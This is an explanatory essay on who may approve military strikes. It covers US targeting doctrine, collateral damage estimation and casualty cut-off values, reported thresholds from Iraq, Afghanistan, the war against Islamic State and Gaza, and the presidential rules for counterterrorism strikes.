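# Who May Approve a Military Strike: Engagement Authority Levels and Sensitive-Target Approval

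## What a strike approval chain is and why it matters

A strike approval chain is the sequence of people who prepare, check and approve a military attack, from the analyst who first proposes a target to the person who gives final permission. The power to give that permission is called target engagement authority, a term also used for the person who holds it. Depending on the strike, this authority may rest with a commander in the field, a general several levels higher, or a defence minister or president. The decision usually moves to a higher level when the expected number of civilian deaths rises or the target becomes politically or legally sensitive.

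The law of war forbids some attacks outright. In the common hard case, where civilians are close to a lawful target, it gives the attacker a standard to apply but does not settle whether the attack is allowed. Armed forces decide in advance, in writing and in some detail, who will apply that standard.

The best public documents on the subject are American. The main one is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' shared doctrine for choosing and attacking targets. It describes the procedure as of September 2018, which later orders may have changed. Much of the detail is not public. For example, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual the US services share, has restricted distribution.

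### One target, from nomination to approval

Suppose a US joint task force, which combines several military services under one commander, is fighting in a city. An enemy brigade has its command post in a former post office, across a narrow street from a six-storey apartment block where people still live. The buildings are invented, but the example follows the US procedure of 2018.

Before anyone identifies the post office as a possible target, the joint force commander sets objectives, in this case to cut the brigade's units off from their orders, and issues guidance on targets. An intelligence analyst then links radio traffic and courier visits to the building and nominates it. Targeting staff open an electronic folder and record what the building is, where it is, what it does for the enemy and which parts of it matter. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016),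 a parent command could delegate this work to the task force, or keep parts of it if the task force lacked the capacity.

Under US doctrine, the post office can be a target only if it performs a function for the enemy. Edition B of NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a capability to create an effect. The United States entered a reservation to keep its own wording.

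A former post office might still serve civilians, so the commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet the target. The 2018 edition makes vetting optional and reserves it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use alongside the military one. The agencies' replies do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the replies are meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

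The next step is validation, in which a board, advised by a military lawyer, asks whether an attack on the post office would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, how and on whose authority force may be used. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing from the period of the Afghan war, describes them as giving the permissions to approve strikes, according to the type of target and the predicted harm to civilians. In Afghanistan at that time, the nationality of the aircraft or other platform carrying out the strike determined which rules applied, so the same building could fall under different permissions depending on who was to bomb it.

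The post office goes on the joint target list if the board validates it, or on a restricted list if the commander also attaches conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The apartment block belongs on the no-strike list, which records what to protect, because the 2009 briefing included housing among no-strike objects.

One of the task force's components, probably the air component, now proposes attacking the post office in a set period, and planners rank it against the other targets the force wants to hit. Specialists called weaponeers choose a munition, a fuse and a direction of approach. They also estimate the harm to the apartment block. The estimate can go through up to five increasingly refined levels, and only the last produces a number of expected casualties. The joint force commander then approves, rejects or changes the ranked list.

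A strike may still need separate approval after the target list is approved. If the rules of engagement let the commander accept the predicted harm, the commander can approve the attack or delegate that approval to a subordinate. If higher authorities have withheld the decision, the target folder goes up to them. US doctrine calls a target sensitive if a planned attack on it warrants review and approval by the defence secretary or the president, and predicted harm to civilians can be one reason.

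Checking continues after approval. If the brigade staff have left the post office overnight, for example, there may no longer be a reason to attack it. The people who carry out the strike need positive identification, which the Joint Staff defined in 2009 as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. The 2018 doctrine lists methods of identification, such as visual recognition and electronic systems, but gives no degree of certainty in that passage. The older wording is more useful to an approver because it at least indicates how sure someone has to be.

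All of this is deliberate targeting, in which planners know of a target and schedule an attack on it or hold one ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody selected in the current planning cycle, normally within the current 24 hours. If a drone crew sees the brigade staff move into a garage behind the apartment block at noon, officers in the operations centre have to find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain a decision, possibly before the staff drive off again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of intelligence to both kinds of targeting, but they accept that a dynamic target may be known in less detail when the weapon is released. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publication 3-60*, the first after that of January 2002, replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and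 "dynamic".

### What the law asks of the person who approves

The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I, sets out these duties more fully than any other treaty. The United States is not a party to it. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the main American objection was to Article 1(4), which extends the treaty to conflicts in which peoples fight colonial domination, alien occupation or racist régimes. That objection was not about the targeting rules, and US doctrine uses much of the same vocabulary as those rules.

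Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective under Article 52(2) if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The post office qualifies because of its use, but the apartment block does not qualify. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt about a dwelling must presume that it is civilian. In 2009 the Joint Staff used the same four criteria of nature, location, purpose and use, but also counted contributions to the enemy's "war sustaining" effort, which is a wider class than contributions to military action.

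The post office is a lawful objective and the residents next door are not, but the law allows for the possibility that an attack on the post office will kill some of them. Article 51(5)(b) sets the limit, known as proportionality, by prohibiting an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach, and a lucky one does not excuse a reckless decision. The article does not set a maximum number of deaths or a formula for weighing lives against military advantage.

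Article 57 turns these principles into duties of precaution, and Quéguiner, writing in the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats it as a primary source for listing an attacker's duties. For the post office, planners must do everything feasible to verify that the building is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to the residents, and must refrain from the attack if the expected harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If hitting a relay mast outside the city would silence the brigade about as well and is likely to endanger civilians less, Article 57(3) calls for striking the mast instead. Most of these duties depend on the circumstances. Algeria declared on joining the treaty, in a text that WIPO reproduces, that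 "feasible" means feasible in view of the circumstances and of the information and means available at the time.

Additional Protocol I places its central duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but does not fix their rank. In the post office case, the phrase could cover the weaponeer, the members of the validation board and the joint force commander, as well as the defence secretary if the folder gets that far. The protocol also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended when it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but does not specify who must do this. A state that wants to establish which officer must make the judgment has to write its own rule.

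### Four devices for regulating a strike

A rule-maker has at least four ways to control attacks like this one, and the documents contain all of them in some form.

The simplest kind of rule is a flat prohibition. Article 40 of the Protocol forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and Article 37 forbids killing by perfidy, such as feigning surrender in order to shoot. No commander, of any rank, can authorise these acts, and no military advantage justifies them. Someone still has to recognise the facts, but once they are clear, it is also clear whether the act is prohibited.

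A no-strike list can include both objects protected by law and objects listed for policy reasons. Germany entered a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) to make it "crystal clear" that attacking a listed object does not always break the law, because the alliance may have listed it for policy reasons. The authority that imposed a policy restriction can lift it, so a pilot may be barred from striking an object that a higher authority could still approve as a target.

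A numerical limit replaces judgment with measurement. In its strictest form, it would forbid any strike expected to kill more than a stated number of civilians. Additional Protocol I contains no rule like this. The Joint Staff's 2009 method began with a more modest test. Analysts drew a hazard area around the target, with a radius based mainly on the danger of flying fragments to a standing person. They rated the risk to a civilian object of concern as low if it lay outside the area and high if it lay inside. Two competent analysts with the same map should get the same result. A high rating called for closer analysis but did not forbid the attack.

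The third device is a standard, such as "excessive", "feasible" or "reasonable certainty", which identifies what the decision-maker should consider but leaves the weighing to their judgment. Two conscientious officers could agree on every fact about the post office, including the expected number of dead, and still disagree about whether that number is excessive.

Finally, a rule can assign the decision to a named level without dictating the outcome. The American rule on sensitive targets requires the defence secretary or the president to approve the attack. If the post office met the criteria for a sensitive target, two defence secretaries could read the same folder and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rule. A colonel who approved the strike alone would break it, even if every later reviewer found the strike proportionate.

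A defence secretary who is assigned the decision must still ask whether the harm would be excessive, just as the colonel would have done, and has no new formula for answering. The Joint Staff listed five questions for a commander to settle before an attack. The last covered both whether the collateral effects were excessive in relation to the expected military advantage and whether the rules of engagement required the decision to go up a level. An officer can look up only the second answer. Under US doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2018, the choice to authorise a strike or to elevate it would not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process", or on casualty estimates alone.

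### Two questions

This reliance on assignment raises the philosophical question of whether an armed force admits that combat ethics cannot be codified when it names someone to decide instead of writing down an answer. To codify ethics here means to state right conduct in rules that a person without good judgment could apply correctly. An armed force might assign decisions because it believes no such rules exist, but it might also have other reasons, such as wanting an official who can be held to account.

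The other question is what the practice implies about letting a machine decide. Software can check a list of forbidden objects or measure a hazard radius. It is much less clear whether a machine could judge when civilian harm is excessive, and whether that ability would entitle it to make a decision the rules now assign to a commander, a minister or a president.

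## How a target is matched to a level of command

In US practice, the rank that may approve a strike depends on the orders in force for the particular operation at the time. General doctrine sets out the procedure but mostly doesn't specify who may decide or the thresholds for civilian harm. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), since replaced by a later edition, both came from rules of engagement and from policy guidance issued by the defence secretary or the president. The orders for an operation are usually secret, and most of the figures known to the public come from journalists and retired officers.

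### What the orders take into account

The type of target matters even before anyone has counted civilians. In 2009 the Joint Staff let the rules of engagement determine whether forces could attack dual-use facilities, which serve both soldiers and civilians. If postal clerks were still sorting civilian mail in one wing of the brigade's command post, the building would be dual-use, and the Joint Chiefs' method would require a full casualty assessment.

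A target's location can also move the decision to a higher level. The Joint Chiefs listed political trouble from a strike near a neighbouring country's territory as one of the things that could make a target sensitive, and so a matter for the defence secretary or the president. This concern can arise even if nobody lives near the target.

The choice of weapon can also affect which level of command must approve a strike. For practical reasons, the Joint Chiefs did not require a formal estimate for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns and heavy machine guns, or for most guns and small rockets fired from aircraft. The legal duty of proportionality still applied. A house could therefore need a formal estimate before an aircraft bombed it but not before a tank shelled it. Without an estimate, commanders had no number that would require them to refer the decision to a higher level.

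Orders also separate deliberate from dynamic strikes, and they sort strikes by the number of expected civilian casualties, or casualty estimate.

### Delegating and withholding

A commander delegates engagement authority by issuing an order that lets a subordinate approve a defined class of strikes, and withholds it by keeping approval of that class at the higher level. A commander who holds the authority does not automatically have the right to delegate it. The Cipher Brief reported that in the war against Islamic State, Lieutenant General Townsend had to approve certain strikes himself until December 2016, when US Central Command, the headquarters above him, allowed him to delegate that approval.

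Instead of delegating authority to someone else, a superior can change which strikes the current holder may approve. For example, raising a general's limit from five expected deaths to ten lets that general approve more strikes.

The Defense Department manual that The Cipher Brief quoted gives two reasons for reserving strikes to senior commanders. These commanders probably understand the wider campaign better, and so can judge what an attack would gain, and they have more resources for taking precautions. Neither reason concerns identifying the target or counting the people near it, and staff who have been watching the building may know more about both than a general does. Reserving approval to senior commanders also takes time. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the task force fighting Islamic State, told Defense Daily in 2021 that a discussion about a target could last hours.

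### The casualty cut-off value

Until 2018, US doctrine used a casualty threshold, the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value (NCV), to determine when a strike needed approval from a higher level of command. The rules of engagement contained the threshold, and analysts compared each strike's casualty estimate with it.

Under the 2009 instruction, analysts recorded an estimate at or below the value as "CDE 5 low", where CDE stands for collateral damage estimation and 5 for the last of its five levels. The commander who held authority under the rules of engagement could then decide whether to strike. Analysts recorded a higher estimate as "CDE 5 high". The strike then needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, through the sensitive-target review process, unless an order had delegated that approval.

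For example, a strike near an office block that empties in the evening might have an estimate of 22 casualties by day and 5 by night. If the rules of engagement set the casualty cutoff value at a hypothetical 10, the strike is CDE 5 high by day and goes to Washington, but at night it is CDE 5 low and a commander in the theatre of war can approve it. This is so even if the target, the bomb and the military advantage are the same.

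The commander's approval would cover only a night attack. If analysts could not use local habits to separate day from night, the Joint Chiefs' default was to start the day at morning nautical twilight, before sunrise. A late arrival by the aircraft could therefore put the strike outside the commander's authority. If the defence secretary had delegated approval of strikes with estimates up to 30, the daytime attack would still be CDE 5 high, but it would not need Washington's approval.

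Real estimates can vary even more between day and night. *Targeting*, a slide set from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, gives an example from Libya where the estimate was 250 by day and 12 by night. The slide carries the restriction "Night time attack only".

A strike rated "low" could still be unlawful. An attack expected to injure three people could be excessive if it gained almost nothing, and the Joint Chiefs restated the rule of proportionality separately from the cut-off value. A strike rated "high" was not automatically forbidden. The estimate covered injuries as well as deaths, so it is hard to compare with the press reports that follow, most of which refer to people killed.

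### Values reported from Afghanistan and Iraq

Gersten traced the idea of a cut-off to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, when he headed the cell that ran Predator drones. By his account, a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car in Kandahar, and the American air commander wanted to attack. A lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that nobody knew who the four people around Omar were, and Omar drove away.

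Some months later, Gersten said, Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance. A commander with a value of six could then attack a target with four civilians nearby without having the same argument again. If he is right, the cut-off began mainly as a way to give commanders more freedom, rather than to protect civilians. But this is one participant's memory after nearly twenty years. Defense Daily dated the term NCV to 2011, but the Joint Chiefs were already using it in February 2009.

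Gersten recalled that the value for Afghanistan depended on the target, with 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

The best-known figure comes from the invasion of Iraq, when air commanders needed Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned airstrike thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. Gordon (2003) reported this in the New York Times article *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*, describing an internal briefing by Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had commanded the allied air war.

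Other sources also support a threshold of about 30. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Iraq war, said in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians to take out Saddam Hussein* that strikes expected to kill 30 or more people needed approval from Rumsfeld or President George W. Bush. Human Rights Watch, in its December 2003 report on the war, wrote only that Rumsfeld "reportedly" had to authorise strikes estimated to cause more than 30 casualties.

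The claim that every request succeeded is less certain because it comes only from Moseley. The journalist Andrew Cockburn later called higher approval "pretty much pro forma", but he too relied on Moseley's figures. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points, discarded many, and found ways to reduce the harm at many others. The official said that between 24 and 28 targets with high estimates went to Bush, and that forces struck 20 of them.

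The two sets of figures may cover different strikes, since Moseley's could include targets that appeared during the war. Even if Rumsfeld refused nothing, staff who knew he would see the proposals may have dropped or changed the worst ones before they reached him. Gordon's report is good evidence that a threshold existed, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

### A ladder from the war against Islamic State

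The task force fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria provides a ladder with named officers. It looked roughly like this in 2015 and 2016:

| Level | Holder | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy commander for operations and intelligence | Peter Gersten, US Air Force | Ran strikes from the operations floor and asked for more authority when an estimate was too high |
| Task force commander | Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland | Could order strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians |
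| Commander of US Central Command | General Lloyd Austin | Answered requests for a value of 15 |
| National level | Defence secretary, then president | Could decide requests that went beyond Central Command |

The limit of 10 comes from Common Dreams (2016), a comment piece relaying a USA Today report of 19 April 2016, which dated the looser rules to the previous autumn. The limits for the other levels come from Defense Daily, which relied mostly on Gersten's recollections. Defense Daily also reported that the value for most targets was zero during much of Barack Obama's presidency, until the end of 2016. The two accounts are consistent if zero was the normal value and MacFarland could go as high as 10 for some targets, but neither source explains how the two figures relate.

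In the 2009 instruction, the cut-off value separated strikes that a combatant commander, such as the head of Central Command, could approve from those that needed approval from Washington. By 2015 officers were also using such cut-offs to divide decisions between generals in the same theatre.

Gersten said he had woken Austin in the middle of the night to ask for a value of 15, and that Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. MacFarland never questioned him either and eventually told him to call Central Command directly. So the higher level approved his requests without making its own judgment, at least in the urgent cases Gersten described. But Gersten may have asked only when his case was strong, and having to call could have discouraged weaker requests.

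### Israeli thresholds after October 2023

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024, reported that Israel had four levels of permitted risk at once: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20.

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli officers often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians. They sometimes accepted a risk of five civilian deaths, and rarely 10 or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel began, Israel's military leadership issued an order that raised the standard limit to 20 civilian deaths per strike. Mid-ranking officers could approve strikes within this limit on a much wider range of targets, including the lowest-ranking fighters.

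Officers still needed senior approval if a target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or health facility, though Kingsley reported that commanders regularly gave it. Four Israeli officers told the newspaper that senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians.

An order issued late on 8 October added a daily limit, under which strikes in Gaza could endanger up to 500 civilians in total. Military officials described the limit as a precaution, but the military removed it two days later. From November 2023 the military tightened some rules and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

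The investigation drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous, and the newspaper checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The Israeli military acknowledged in its response that its rules of engagement had changed, but said its forces had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law". It called the conflict "unprecedented and hardly comparable" to others and pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza.

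### Why the United States dropped the number

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily three years later that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The change appears in the classified edition C of the 2009 instruction. In June 2021 it was still unclear whether a planned Pentagon policy on civilian harm would restore the value or introduce a non-numerical substitute.

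Garlasco said that civilian harm mitigation had replaced the value. He meant a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation, payments to victims and changes in tactics. These measures may protect more people than the value did, but they do not establish when a duty officer should refer a strike to a higher commander. Officers still had the rules of engagement, the casualty estimate and their own judgment to make that decision. This fits the 2018 joint doctrine, under which a number alone would not determine whether a strike went higher.

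People who favoured a number valued it partly because it prompted discussion. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, called it a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what civilian harm was acceptable. A number also makes referral predictable, and much easier to enforce than an instruction to "refer the difficult cases". Two officers with the same estimate and the same value should send the same strike upwards, and an investigator can later check whether they did.

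Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, argued that air commanders are too far removed from the people on the ground to do without such checks. He also said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but low values often come with other restraints whose effects would be hard to separate from theirs.

One danger is that officers will treat the number as an allowance. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking Israeli officers might read the daily limit of 500 as a quota they had to reach. He was describing a cumulative limit, and the American value worked differently, since a strike below it still had to be proportionate. Yet Gersten's account of the American value's origin shows how easily officers can treat a threshold for referral as permission, because a commander who had a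 value of six and counted four civilians was supposed to regard the argument as over.

A cut-off also gives staff a reason to keep the estimate just below it. This is often desirable, because attacking at night, using a delayed fuse or changing the direction of approach can lower both the estimate and the real danger. But analysts can also make choices that change only the estimate. Under the 2009 method, they could assess nearby buildings one by one or treat them all as the weakest type, which could produce a higher number. The Joint Chiefs required analysts to be consistent and to report their assumptions to the commander, which makes manipulation easier to detect if someone reads those assumptions. None of the critics Defense Daily quoted described a case of manipulation.

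Another complaint is that the same cut-off may apply whether the target is a senior commander or a lookout. Setting separate values for different targets, as Gersten recalled, partly addresses this. The cut-off also only determines who must approve the strike, and that person can then weigh the target's importance. But the higher official reviews only strikes above the cut-off, so a pointless strike with a low casualty estimate never reaches them.

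David Deptula, a retired air force general, particularly criticized the value of zero. He argued that it went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. If zero only means that a strike must go to a higher commander, who can still approve it, the limit is less strict than he suggests. His point about delay still holds, especially if the target is likely to move.

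Garlasco objected that the Pentagon did not compare predicted deaths with actual ones, and said that his own work on Iraq in 2003 had used old census figures. Howard replied that many factors affect civilian casualties, so it was generally impractical to measure what a particular estimation tool contributed. Larry Lewis, who had worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were possible and necessary.

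If Garlasco is right, the difference between 10 and 11 expected casualties means little, and the Joint Chiefs themselves warned against presenting an estimate as a "casualty count". Removing the cut-off does not solve this problem, because commanders continued to use the estimates after 2018, and an unreliable figure can mislead them whether they apply a threshold or use their own judgment.

### Strikes that bypass the ladder

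Some attacks cannot wait for approval from a higher headquarters. In the 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs stated that the estimation method did not limit a commander's right of self-defence, including when there were "troops in contact", meaning ground forces already fighting the enemy. If soldiers under fire from the apartment block call for an airstrike, their commander does not have to finish a casualty worksheet before protecting them.

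Force used under this exception must not exceed what is needed to respond decisively to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This limit is also a kind of proportionality, but it compares the response with the threat, and the Joint Chiefs warned against confusing it with the effort to limit civilian harm. A broad reading of hostile intent lets more strikes bypass the normal approval process.

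Time-sensitive targets need not pose an immediate threat. The Joint Staff defined them as targets that a joint force commander has designated for immediate response, either because they are valuable and fleeting or because they endanger friendly forces. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the estimation method should not be the "sole justification" for delaying such a strike. This was not a general exemption, because a commander could still delay if the identification was doubtful or the rules of engagement withheld the authority.

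During the 2003 war, Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff said that these strikes still received a legal review, though a much faster one, and had to meet criteria set beforehand. But a Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had failed to make adequate estimates for all the strikes on Iraqi leaders because it believed there was too little time. Without a reliable estimate, commanders cannot reliably tell whether a strike meets the threshold of 30.

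US forces carried out 50 of these leadership strikes and killed none of the intended targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four and found they had killed 42 civilians. Better casualty estimates might have stopped some of the strikes or sent them to Rumsfeld for approval, but would not have corrected the intelligence about where the leaders were. Much of that intelligence came from satellite phones whose signals gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres.

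## How sensitive targets reach the defence secretary or the president

Under US doctrine, a planned attack on a sensitive target goes to the president or the defence secretary for approval. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the combatant commanders, who each run US operations in a region or field, normally set the working criteria for sensitivity in the plans, orders and rules of engagement for each operation. They therefore have a large say in which of their own strikes go up for review.

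### What makes a target sensitive

The Joint Chiefs' 2018 list of triggers starts with a high probability of harm to civilians. It also covers political or diplomatic trouble, hostile public reaction at home or abroad, and environmental harm, such as contaminated water or the release of chemical, biological or radiological material.

In 2009 the Joint Staff described sensitive targets more narrowly. Besides strikes above the casualty cut-off value, they normally included only targets that the president or the defence secretary had designated because attacking them carried "unacceptable strategic risk". Since either official could still approve the attack, "unacceptable" presumably meant a risk that a theatre commander could not accept alone. The cut-off value is gone from the 2018 edition, but a target still needs higher approval when the expected collateral damage exceeds the theatre's own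 criteria for sensitive targets, which could include a numerical limit.

A target with a low casualty estimate can still be sensitive under the other criteria. Suppose the enemy brigade leaves the post office and sets up in a waterworks on the edge of the city, where two civilians work the night shift. The casualty estimate is two, and the commander may approve strikes with estimates of up to ten. But the waterworks stores chlorine and supplies water to half the city. In the 2009 method, analysts multiplied the affected area of nearby buildings and gathering places by their population density and a casualty factor. This calculation did not count people harmed by a drifting chlorine cloud or made ill a week later by untreated water. The Joint Staff therefore had analysts check for toxic plumes and environmental hazards at the first of the five levels, before they drew a hazard area around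 the target.

An attack can have political consequences even if it kills no one. An attack without explosives can still need special handling, because the Joint Chiefs asked staff to describe the diplomatic and public relations risks of non-lethal methods too.

The Joint Chiefs warned against confusing sensitive targets with time-sensitive ones, though a target can be both. They gave the example of a ballistic missile site whose estimated collateral damage exceeds the permitted level. Such a site needs the fastest decision and the most senior approver. The doctrine calls for planning time-sensitive targets in advance, which should let staff finish some of the approval work before the missiles appear.

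### Following a case upwards

The US process for these cases is Sensitive Target Approval and Review (STAR). The instruction that governs it, CJCSI 3122.06, is classified. A list of directives compiled by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) marked edition D, dated 12 November 2013, as secret. Public documents show what can trigger a referral and who makes the final decision, but most of the steps in between have to be inferred from general targeting doctrine.

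The waterworks would probably enter the system like any other target. Under the 2018 doctrine, component commanders, national agencies, supporting commands and the joint force commander's own staff can nominate targets. Its folder would then go through the same checks as the post office's.

In the 2009 briefing, planners chose a weapon and estimated its effects before the commander's decision stage, when staff checked who had authority and sought higher approval if necessary. This order is sensible because a different weapon can remove the reason for the referral. If a small bomb with a delayed fuse would wreck the brigade's offices and leave the chlorine tanks intact, the commander might not need to refer the strike.

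If the case goes up for approval, the file probably contains at least what an ordinary target file does. The Joint Chiefs listed four kinds of information: data on the target, the weapons and forces required, the collateral damage estimate and the expected losses. The electronic folder behind the file also holds legal information. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* adds that folders needed a statement of intelligence gain and loss before intelligence agencies vetted them. For example, if US forces are listening to the brigade's radios, destroying the waterworks would also destroy a source of intelligence. A STAR file would presumably also explain which criterion the strike exceeds and why no milder option would do.

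The combatant commander's staff and lawyers probably review a sensitive target first, followed by the Joint Staff in Washington, whose instruction governs the process. Public doctrine does not specify which cases the defence secretary can decide and which need the president's approval.

### Three presidents' rules for strikes outside war zones

The sensitive target approval and review (STAR) process assumes a military campaign with a theatre commander. The United States has also killed terrorism suspects in countries where it was not openly at war, such as Yemen and Somalia, and the CIA carried out some of those strikes. Military procedure could not cover all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Target Development* notes that the Pentagon's manual on developing targets does not govern the CIA's lethal operations.

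Successive presidents therefore issued rules for every agency that conducted such strikes. Barack Obama's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) applied outside "areas of active hostilities". By 2016, according to Human Rights First, a US advocacy group, the administration counted only Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan as such areas. Donald Trump replaced the guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Joe Biden replaced those rules in 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which revoked them once country plans were in place. The second Trump administration loosened the rules again in 2025, so the 2022 text is not a reliable guide to current practice.

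The government released all three with passages blacked out. In the table, "deputies" are the second-ranking officials of the departments concerned, "principals" are the heads of those departments, and the "counterterrorism group" is a committee of officials from several agencies, chaired from the White House.

| | 2013 guidance | 2017 principles | 2022 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | The agency that would conduct the strike nominates a person | The head of that agency proposes "operating principles", which can cover a whole campaign | The head of that agency proposes a country plan and named people |
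| Who reviews | Lawyers, the National Counterterrorism Center, the counterterrorism group, deputies and principals | Lawyers, the counterterrorism group and deputies; principals in some cases | Lawyers, the National Counterterrorism Center, the counterterrorism group and deputies; principals optional for named people |
| Who approves | The agency head if the principals are unanimous and the president knows; otherwise the president | The president for a new terrorist group and some undisclosed cases; otherwise the deputies, unless agencies disagree | The president |
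| Certainty about the target | Near certainty that the right person is present | Not public | Near certainty that the person belongs to a covered group; other wording not public |
| Certainty about civilians | Near certainty of no deaths or injuries | The same | The same |

Under the 2013 procedure, the president first approved an operational plan, which set out the objectives, the legal basis, the weapons and surveillance available, and how long the authority would last. An agency could then nominate people under that plan. The agency's file on each person had to note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and explain why capture was not feasible and why the local government could not or would not deal with the threat. The deputies asked whether something short of killing would reduce the danger, how the strike would affect US interests in the region, and whether it would expose an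 intelligence source.

Under the 2013 rules, if all the principals agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve a person as a target after receiving confirmation that President Obama had been informed. The agency head could not delegate this approval. Obama made the decision when the proposed target was a US person, or when the principals disagreed and the agency head still wanted to go ahead.

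In 2017 the White House left much of the detail to the agencies' proposals. Each set of operating principles had to state the kinds of operation proposed, their expected tempo and the level to which approval would be delegated. A proposal did not have to distinguish named, high-value targets from others. Once the government approved the principles, it could leave individual decisions to the officials they specified.

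The threat test also shifted from the individual to the group. In 2013 a named person had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to US persons. The published 2017 test applied to the group, which had to be in ongoing hostilities with the United States or pose such a threat to it. Miyake, a Japanese legal scholar, says the administration was unwilling even to acknowledge the 2017 rules, which the ACLU and the New York Times sued to obtain. Miyake treats them as a loosening of the 2013 procedure, which is fair even though the standard for civilians stayed the same.

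The 2022 memorandum brought back the test for individuals and required the president to approve each name, which gave him a larger formal role than in 2013. It also allowed exceptions, called variances, for strikes on people not on the approved list and for cases where an agency could not meet the usual criteria. The president could grant these case by case or in advance as part of a country plan. US persons could be targeted only through a variance, after a Justice Department legal analysis. Agencies kept their existing authority to defend US personnel and partners under attack or facing imminent attack.

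### Approving a person and approving a strike

After a president approves a person as a target, someone else may still have to approve the attack. The clearest public evidence of this comes from 2013 Pentagon slides that The Intercept published in 2015. The slides are from a study of strikes carried out in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 by Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the military's most secretive units.

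One slide divided the process into two steps. In the first, a task force gathered intelligence on a person and summarised it in what officials called a "baseball card". The case passed through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary to the deputies and principals, and finally to the president. His approval allowed an attack within the next 60 days.

In the second step, the task force needed agreement on the strike itself from the regional command, and from the US ambassador and the CIA station chief in the country concerned. The host government was also supposed to agree. The slide summed up the rule as "One Disagrees = STOP". In practice, the host's veto seems to have been weaker. A former Yemeni official told The Intercept that the Americans had almost never coordinated strikes with President Ali Abdullah Saleh. Somalia's security minister said his government sometimes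 heard of a strike only while it was under way.

In this system, the president decided whether a man was dangerous enough to kill, and officials further down had to judge the scene when a drone found him. The president could decide from a file weeks ahead, but the file could not show who would be beside the man at the time of the strike. A STAR case is probably different, because the defence secretary would normally see a casualty estimate for a particular place and weapon.

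Time limits can affect the second decision. A former senior special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the whole case if the 60 days ran out, which could create pressure to shoot before then. The limit also meant that someone had to check whether old intelligence was still true. Under the 2022 memorandum, approval of a named person as a target lasted until the next annual review unless the president directed otherwise.

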